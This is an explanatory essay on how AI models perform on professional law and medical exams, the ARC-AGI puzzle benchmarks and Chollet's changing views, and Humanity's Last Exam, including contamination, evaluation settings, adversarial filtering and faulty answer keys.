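Other legal scholars worried more about contamination. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that one must assume GPT-4 had seen all past bar questions with their answers, since OpenAI described checks for leaked questions on standard benchmarks but not on this exam. The multiple-choice questions came from material that the examiners sell, so a leak is less likely but still possible. The article still calls the result "unquestionably impressive", because parts of the exam require candidates to draft memos about complicated legal situations.

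Newer models have done much better on law school finals. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and other professors at the University of Maryland gave their own exams to successive OpenAI models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) gives the early results. GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades from B+ to D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, the reasoning model o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. It got its worst grade in administrative law because the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent on the powers of government agencies, after the model's training data ended.

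In spring 2026 the professors tested GPT-5.5, whose grades ran from A+ to B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes their view that the model did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse. They suggest that models may have reached a plateau on legal tests, but acknowledge that their sample of eight exams is small and the difference may be noise. The grading curve also stops at A+, which leaves little room to show improvement.

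The gap between multiple-choice and written answers appears in other countries too. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top historical human scores on all four of the Indian multiple-choice law exams it tried. On written papers, five graders each gave the model a lower total than the human answers, by 9 to 50 marks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 out of 30 on Thai bar essays, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and five other models scored between 8 and 12. The usual pass mark is 15, which 15 of 42 students reached. Success on the American exam is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles the law of a country that its training data covers less well.

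### Medical scores with and without a patient

Scores on medical exams rose just as fast. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 51% and GPT-4 scored 78% on the 2021 exam that American plastic surgeons take during their training. Among 1,255 trainees, those scores ranked in the 3rd and 97th percentiles. By 2026, models had nearly perfect scores on licensing exams.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge reaches people who need it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers. The researchers randomly divided 1,298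 UK adults into four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or the health service's website. Each participant received up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers per group between August and October 2024.

They also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

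| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, though the models alone had done so in 94.9%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one, which would mean a success rate a little under half if the chatbot users succeeded about a third of the time. The chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the controls. The models alone were also much worse at this than at naming conditions, choosing correctly in 56.3% of cases.

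The models suggested a relevant condition less often in conversation because people left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then often failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than choosing at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

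To see whether an exam would have predicted this, Bean and colleagues picked 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but people using them sometimes succeeded less than 20% of the time even where the models scored above 80%. Whoever writes a licensing question has already done part of the doctor's work by choosing the relevant symptoms and putting them in medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient did not close the gap. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on a given scenario did not predict how real people would do on it.

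The three models are old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher but doubt that users will benefit as much. The participants were also acting out a written case. A person who is actually ill can answer questions about symptoms the scenario leaves out, and has a stronger reason to pay attention.

### When an exam format makes a model look worse

An exam format can also exaggerate failure. In another medical study, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 64 responses to only four cases, each presented in 16 variants. The model had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now) and could not ask questions.

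Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested other models on similar and identical cases in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 multiple-choice attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

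Free conversation does not always improve the models' scores. In a second experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, which used the 60 original cases and six models, the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies 17% of the time with the exam format and 50% of the time in free text. Every one of those free-text errors was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as C and not D. Many answers also told the patient to go straight to hospital if a further symptom appeared, which a single letter cannot express. The results show that the 51.6% depends heavily on how the test turns advice into a grade, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers did not test it.

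### Trials that found a benefit

In the study by Bean and colleagues, patients decided what to tell the chatbot. In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that led the conversation instead. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, and the other four asked questions before giving a final list of possible conditions. The four that asked questions were significantly more accurate. In 72–78% of cases, their top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user reported receiving from a clinician. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot.

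This is good evidence that the missing step was partly due to the model's instructions. A model that passes exams may not ask a patient enough questions by default, but it can when told to. However, the trial had no group without AI, and it measured the chatbot's list rather than what users understood or did, so it cannot show that patients are better off with the chatbot than with a search engine.

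*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Chinese trial that did have a control group. It randomly assigned 2,069 people at two hospitals to see a specialist directly or to talk to a chatbot first, with or without help from staff. The chatbot took a medical history and sent the specialist a report. Patients who used it alone spent 3.14 minutes with the specialist, compared with 4.41 in the control group, and rated communication 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44. Help from staff made no difference, so ordinary patients could evidently give this chatbot useful information. The specialists rated its reports far above the usual ones, but the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial mainly measured time and satisfaction, and a shorter consultation is a benefit only if the specialist misses nothing.

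Trials with clinicians have also given mixed results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of family doctors. About half the officers had a model that commented on their notes as they wrote them. Expert reviewers found that these officers were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, though the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

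Like the British participants, the Kenyan officers made limited use of good advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert and judged its advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed it fully in only 195 and ignored it in 232.

Law students have gained more from AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomised trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota, in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. The students worked from a package of legal materials, so they did not have to get the facts from a confused client. They also knew enough law to judge the AI's answers, while Bean's participants could not judge the medical answers they received.

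### What the exam certifies

Medical licensing exams work for people because those who can answer the questions have usually spent years learning medicine in ways that also teach them to interview patients and notice inconsistencies in what patients say. A person's score is therefore evidence of skills the exam doesn't test directly. That inference is weaker for a model, as it was with GPT-4's A on Caplan's midterm, because a model may have the tested skill without the others.

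*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) applies this argument to medicine, saying that a licensing score measures recall on structured questions, while a real patient discloses only part of the story. It argues that models learn to continue the text in front of them, and that nothing in this training teaches them to notice what is missing. The SymptomAI trial counts against the strong form of this claim, because changing a model's instructions was enough to make it ask for the missing facts. The trial fits a weaker claim, that models have the skill but do not reliably use it unprompted, which an exam would not detect either.

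Martínez similarly points out that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. This mismatch between the exam and legal practice applies to human candidates too, but they have also been through law school.

Defenders of the exams can reply that a high score still shows that a model has some knowledge of the subject. A model that knew no law and guessed among four options would get about 50 of 200 questions right, and GPT-4 got about 151, so the likelihood ratio against pure guessing is enormous. Memorisation is a more serious alternative explanation, but Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios for their study, and the models still named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* agrees that knowledge is not what the models lack.

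The two arguments are compatible and bear on different beliefs. Anyone who thought in 2022 that language models did not know enough law or medicine to pass a professional exam should have changed their mind by the end of 2023. Exam scores gave no strong reason to abandon the view that patients would get little from the models, but people who hold that view do have reason to consider the Chinese and Kenyan results, including the part of the Kenyan result that supports it.

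## ARC-AGI and its author's changing view

Professional exams reward knowledge, and language models have a great deal of it. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the popular neural network toolkit Keras, designed ARC-AGI as a test on which knowledge would be little help. Language models failed it for five years. The best models now score above 95% on all three versions, and Chollet has revised some of the conclusions he drew from the early failures.

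### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. He distinguished this from skill, which is how well a system does a task. To measure intelligence this way, a tester has to consider what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from anything it has met.

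A program that has played ten million games of chess against itself may play far better than a person who has played 50. By Chollet's definition, though, the person probably has more intelligence, because they needed so little practice to play passably. A high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can train a program to do well at almost any task.

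The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is only efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as one sign of it. If that is right, a test of efficient learning is informative but does not measure other parts of intelligence.

### The grid puzzles

The 2019 paper also introduced a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

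A simple ARC puzzle might start with a pair of grids. The first has a green ring on a black background, and in the second the black cells inside the ring have turned yellow. The rule could be to colour the middle of the grid yellow. But the next pair has a green ring in one corner and a green U-shape in the middle, and only the cells inside the ring turn yellow. The rule must be to colour whatever green completely encloses, wherever it is in the grid. The solver then gets a larger grid with six irregular green shapes and has to fill the two that are closed.

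Most people would work this out quickly, even if they had never seen the puzzle before. They need only the idea of inside and outside. Chollet tried to limit all the puzzles to basic ideas like this, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that people and machines would start with much the same relevant knowledge.

Chollet expected memorisation to fail on ARC-AGI because each puzzle has its own rule and the test puzzles are private. In his account, a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing, then retrieves and applies the one that best fits the prompt. This can make it very skilled at tasks that resemble its training data. A new puzzle has no stored program, so the solver has to combine familiar operations into a new one, and Chollet thought language models had no way to do that.

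### Scores up to 2024

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Scores on MATH rose sharply over the same years. Programs that tried combinations of grid operations by brute force had scored up to 50% on ARC-AGI years earlier. Chollet concluded that making language models larger would not enable them to deal with new problems.

In June 2024 François Chollet helped to launch ARC Prize, an organisation that runs the benchmark and a competition around it. Around then he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years by drawing the whole industry into language models. TechRadar was still running the remark as its quote of the day in October 2026, when the scores behind it were out of date (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

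Others drew a stronger conclusion from the puzzles, that a model able to solve them would be close to general AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled a clip of his 2024 interview with Chollet "If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI". According to TwinMind's machine-made summary of the same name, the two men discuss whether a score of 80%, about the human average, could mean that general AI was a year away, provided the model had not trained on material that anticipates the puzzles. The summary does not make clear which of them proposed what.

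### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize published *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, which reports how an early version of o3 did on 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of computing power. The reasoning model's FrontierMath results had also surprised forecasters.

| Setting | Answers sampled per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
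| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. The higher setting of o3 used about 172 times as much computing power as the lower one and solved about 12 more puzzles, at roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle. These costs are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised twice because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. OpenAI released a different version in April 2025.

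OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet had published these for practice and the test used different puzzles, so this was not contamination. But by his own definition, a score after practice is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score without it. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not say how much the training contributed to the result.

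### What Chollet revised and what he kept

Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which he had said language models could not do, and that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. He argued that brute force did not explain the scores, because no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to them. He also expected costs to fall fast enough for such systems to compete with human labour on these tasks fairly soon.

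Chollet did not withdraw his account of earlier language models. He thought o3 was a different kind of system, which searched through many possible chains of reasoning until it found one that worked. He could count the result as support for his theory because he had already recommended a related method, in which a neural network guides a search for programs. ARC Prize had published an article on combining deep learning with program search in October 2024, two months before the result.

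Chollet admitted he could only speculate about how o3 worked. If OpenAI had mainly given a language model more training in writing out its reasoning, the older models were missing much less than he had thought. Even by his own account, OpenAI, the company he said had delayed general AI, had built o3 around a language model.

Chollet denied that o3 was general AI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He estimated that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test, on which a clever person with no training would score over 95%. He wrote that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, but his post gave no date for this.

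A year later, Chollet still thought that bigger models alone would not be enough. The abstract of his talk in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) states that training on ever more data had stopped improving true generalisation. ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models, but maintained that general AI would need further new ideas.

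### ARC-AGI-2

By the end of 2024 the first version was close to saturation even without o3, since a combination of low-compute competition programs could score 81%. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format but made the puzzles more complex, so that a system could not solve them just by using more computing power. The organisation had been working on it since 2022, long before o3 existed.

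Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best scored 24%. The year's defining method was the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a program for each puzzle, checks how well it performs and revises it repeatedly. The example grids make this possible, because a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong.

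Large commercial models improved faster. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and several models had passed 90% by the end of July. Competition entries, which must run without internet access, caught up in December. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% with open-source AI. Four teams passed the 85% that ARC Prize had set for its grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That model is tiny by current standards, so training on this kind of puzzle can evidently raise scores substantially without much general ability.

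### ARC-AGI-3 and the argument over settings

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to explore, work out the rules and plan. The earlier versions supplied all the evidence in the examples, so they could not test whether a system can find evidence on its own. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

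The scoring follows from Chollet's definition, because it counts how many moves a system needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, argues that fewer moves also mean less data and less risk. For each level:

score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 moves, the AI scores 25% if it needs 20 and 1% if it needs 100. A model can therefore finish every level and still have a low total. It would score about 8% if it took 3.6 times as many moves as the human.

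At launch the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July. The commentator Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

OpenAI then objected to the test conditions. ARC Prize's standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company adds that the model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. (The title claims a threefold rise, so OpenAI's own starting figure was presumably higher than the official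 7.8%.)

Chollet accepted much of the objection. He ruled out software built for the benchmark, but thought it fair to use general settings that any customer can switch on, if testers report them and the cost. ARC Prize had good reason to exclude custom software. Claude Opus 4.6, running inside a hand-made program, scored 97.1% on a game the program's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Letting a model remember its own reasoning is different from adding custom software, since human players remember theirs.

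In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The model needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that the top scores had risen a little further by late November. The standard-software figure in the table comes from Faisal.

| Version | Launched | Task | Early score | Top score, late 2026 |
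|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from example grids | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5%, shared by several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Same format, more complex rules | 24% (best 2025 competition entry) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Explore a game with no instructions | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 100% with the developer's settings (GPT-6.2 Astra); 81.2% with standard software (Claude Fable 5.2) |

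GPT-6.2 Astra got only 70.3% with the standard software, so the choice of settings decides which model is ahead. The scores also leave out cost, a serious omission for a test based on a definition of intelligence as efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

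### Whether models find the rules that people find

A right answer does not prove that a model found the intended rule. In the puzzle with the green rings, a model could colour any black cell that has green somewhere above, below, left and right of it. That works for rings but fails inside an open spiral, where a cell can have green on every side without being enclosed.

Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who warned against reading too much into a benchmark's name, built ConceptARC with her co-workers. It is a set of 160 easier puzzles in Chollet's format, with ten for each of 16 ideas such as inside and outside. In 2023 results, people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 33%. In 2025 the group asked reasoning models, including o3, to state the rule as well as the answer. Given the grids as text, the best models produced about as many correct answers as people did, but their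 rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended idea much less often than people's rules did. Given the grids as images, the models produced much worse answers, though many of the rules they stated were right.

The group's work therefore suggests that scores can overstate or understate a model's ability, depending on how the tester presents the puzzle. One weakness is that a model, like a person, may not have used the rule it states afterwards. The models tested are also at least a year old.

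ARC Prize observed a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. This looks much more like finding the rule than trying moves at random. The evidence is less flattering for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 roughly tied with two rivals and improved on the older Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It could state the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

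Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about the whole ARC-AGI series, that it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Neither Mitchell's study nor Ning's reported results include the models that now score near 100%, so it is still uncertain how far those models' skill extends beyond ARC-AGI-3.

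### Shifting goalposts or locating what is missing

The charge of moving the goalposts is easy to support. The benchmark has "AGI" in its name, each new version has appeared as models were mastering the last or soon after, and each time ARC Prize has said that general AI is still some way off. Chollet's description of the first version also changed in tone. In a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he calls it the most basic test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations he could design, and says that passing it shows an ability above zero. People who remembered the 2024 clip had reason to feel that a pass had counted for more before anyone achieved one.

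ARC Prize says in its defence that it never treated a pass as proof of general AI. In the December 2024 post, Chollet wrote that the organisation had said so dozens of times that year. While ARC-AGI-3 was still unsolved, Lukas Donkers, one of its designers, told Push to Talk for *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the test would not mean general AI had arrived, but that an unsolved test showed it had not.

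This position is consistent, as the odds rule shows. Suppose a general AI would pass 99% of the time and a lesser system 50% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that a system is a general AI by 50, while a pass roughly doubles them. Someone who holds this view can therefore give failures much more weight than passes without changing the test's meaning afterwards. Unlike most sceptics, Chollet also said publicly that o3 had an ability he had thought missing, and he estimated in advance what the next version of the test would show.

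The successive versions have therefore been a reasonable way of finding what models could not yet do, but a poor guide to how long models would take to do it. A model took five years to pass 85% on the first version, no more than 15 months on the second and, if the developer's settings count, just over five months on the third. The weaknesses ARC Prize identified were real, but none proved to be a lasting barrier. The claim that language models had delayed general AI by five to ten years looks much weaker now that systems built on them have done well on all three tests.

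Chollet seems to expect a great deal of AI. In 2021 he predicted that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years, and The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* reports that in 2026 he said this was becoming more obvious by the day. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will look for an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Chollet's 2024 criterion was about tasks that ordinary people find easy. If ordinary people find the new tasks hard, a low score will no longer show that models lack something most people have, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.

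## Humanity's Last Exam and the dispute over academic tests

Chollet looked for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for models, whereas Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that almost nobody can answer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released it in January 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MATH and MMLU, was one of its senior supervisors. The two organizations wanted a test that could still distinguish between the best models, which already scored above 90% on MMLU.

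### How the makers chose the questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026) describes how the organisers compiled the exam. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Each question had to have a single short answer that a program could check and that a quick web search would not find. One question asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

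Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on the leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two smaller or earlier versions of o1 for questions without images. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be a lucky guess. Choosing test questions because current systems fail them is called adversarial filtering.

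Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models could not answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these down to 6,000 candidates. After final approval and a round of corrections, the makers published 2,500 questions and kept another set private.

### Why the first scores had to be low

Suppose a model tries 1,000 candidate questions. It always gets 600 right, always gets 200 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time, so it scores about 70%. The exam's makers keep only the 300 or so questions it missed, which are the 200 it always gets wrong and about 100 of the uncertain ones. Its score on those questions is therefore zero. When the unchanged model takes the finished exam, it gets about half of the 100 uncertain questions right and scores about 50 out of 300, or 17%.

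A much weaker model that got only 100 of the 1,000 right would also start near zero, so the starting score is almost no guide to how good a model is. Later rises are misleading too. If a new model solves 60% of the 300 questions, its exam score is several times the old model's 17%. But if it also answers the 700 questions the old model got right, the score on the original 1,000 has gone from 70% to 88%.

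The makers did not publish how each model scored on the rejected questions, but the totals give a hint. About 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts failed to defeat the models. At least one leading model therefore solved roughly four out of five attempts, although specialists were trying to write questions that would beat them. (Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question.)

Luck played a smaller part in the real exam than in the example, because up to six models had to fail a question. If six models each had an even chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another, all six would miss it only once in 64 tries. Some luck remained, since GPT-4o and o1 were used to filter the questions and still scored 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. The makers attribute this to inconsistent guessing, and warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Claude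 4 Sonnet, a newer model that was not used in the filtering, scored 7.8%. Chance and selection could therefore explain a rise of several points, but are unlikely to explain one of 50.

Filtering also distorts the exam's second measure, which compares how confident each model said it was in its answers with how often it was right. GPT-4o's calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between the two, was 89 percentage points, so it was confident in nearly every answer, though almost all were wrong. A model that says it is 90% confident on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. If the exam keeps only the 100 questions it missed, the model will be 90% confident on all of them and right on none. Some of the overconfidence must come from this effect, although the paper presents it as a failure of the models to recognise their limits.

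### From 2.7% to 60%

Vellum, a software company, republishes Anthropic's results for Anthropic's 2026 models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on an Anthropic model card, gives the results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's figures are slightly higher than those in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reports that company's own tests of other firms' models. The highest score among the 16 models in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* is Kimi K3.1 Pro's, which its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published in October 2026.

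| Model | Without tools | With tools | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | | The exam's makers |
| o1 | 8.0% | | The exam's makers |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | | The exam's makers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | | 70.0% | Moonshot |

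Tools such as web search and code raise scores by several points, but they also make cheating easier, because people discuss the exam online. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It then had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had found it on such a site. Other developers may be less strict, so Kimi's 70.0% is hard to compare with Anthropic's 65.0%.

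Contamination could also inflate the scores without tools, since the public questions have been online since early 2025. The private set exists to detect this, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty has probably trained on the public ones. But the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, does not report results on the private set, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

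Safety rules, by contrast, lower scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions and still scored 53%. If the testers marked refusals as wrong, the model got about 58% of the questions it answered right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that stop the public version from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology, and biology and medicine make up 11% of the exam. When Fable 5 refused a question, Artificial Analysis let an older Claude model answer instead, which may explain why Artificial Analysis reported a slightly higher score.

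In September 2026 the exam's makers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an edition that they update continually. They corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. The same model will score lower on this version, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam as a legacy test. Artificial Analysis' main index now uses a selection of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning.

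### Wrong answer keys

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were not expected to check every solution in full, because many questions were too specialised. In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI systems for biology, concluded that about 30% of the answers to the exam's chemistry and biology questions were likely wrong.

The makers had already audited the questions twice before the release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions, used the errors to find and fix similar questions, and repeated the process with another 200. They estimate that experts still disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. A later review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions that FutureHouse had proposed found a rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's own figure, when the makers counted a question as faulty if a single reviewer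 objected.

"Humanity's Last Exam" defends the lower figure of 15% by saying that reviewers sometimes lacked a crucial fact, such as the result in a decades-old paper, and withdrew their objection once they saw it. That is reasonable, but the person defending the answer was often the one who had written it. The 15% also measures disagreement, not error, so the true share of wrong answers could be lower or higher.

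Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly makes wrong answer keys much more common among those that remain. A model that solves a question correctly will not match a wrong key, so the question counts as one the model failed and passes the filter. Suppose only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and all of them got through. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The prizes added to the problem, since a contributor could earn money from a question that models failed only because its key was wrong.

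These errors limit how high a model can score. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and a model never gives the same wrong answers, a perfect model would score 84.6%, and Fable 5.1's 60.9% would mean it solved about 72% of the questions with correct keys. This adjustment is rough, but a leading model in 2026 was probably closer to the highest achievable score than its raw score suggests.

### How experts read the rise

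In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% on the exam by the end of that year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached only half that score, and Mythos Preview passed 50% without tools in 2026. The researchers have consistently said that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own or has general intelligence. They excluded open-ended questions from the start, so they did not invent this limit after models improved.

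Others gave the low scores more weight than the method allows. In February 2026, Texas A&M (2026), whose instructor Tung Nguyen contributed questions, described an exam so broad and difficult that current AI systems "consistently fail it". The low scores did show that models still had gaps in specialised knowledge. But the makers had searched for those gaps and discarded questions that models could answer, so models were bound to fail the exam, at least at first.

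Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), go further and call it fundamentally misleading to measure AI with tests of human ability. Their argument fits licensing exams well, because examiners rely on human candidates having learned more than the exam tests. It fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because no person is expected to pass it, its paper gives no human baseline, and its makers chose questions that AI models got wrong. The harder question for this exam is whether correct answers to its 2,500 very specialised questions show expertise in the fields they come from. A historian who can read one Palmyrene inscription can usually read others, while a model might have learned only that one.

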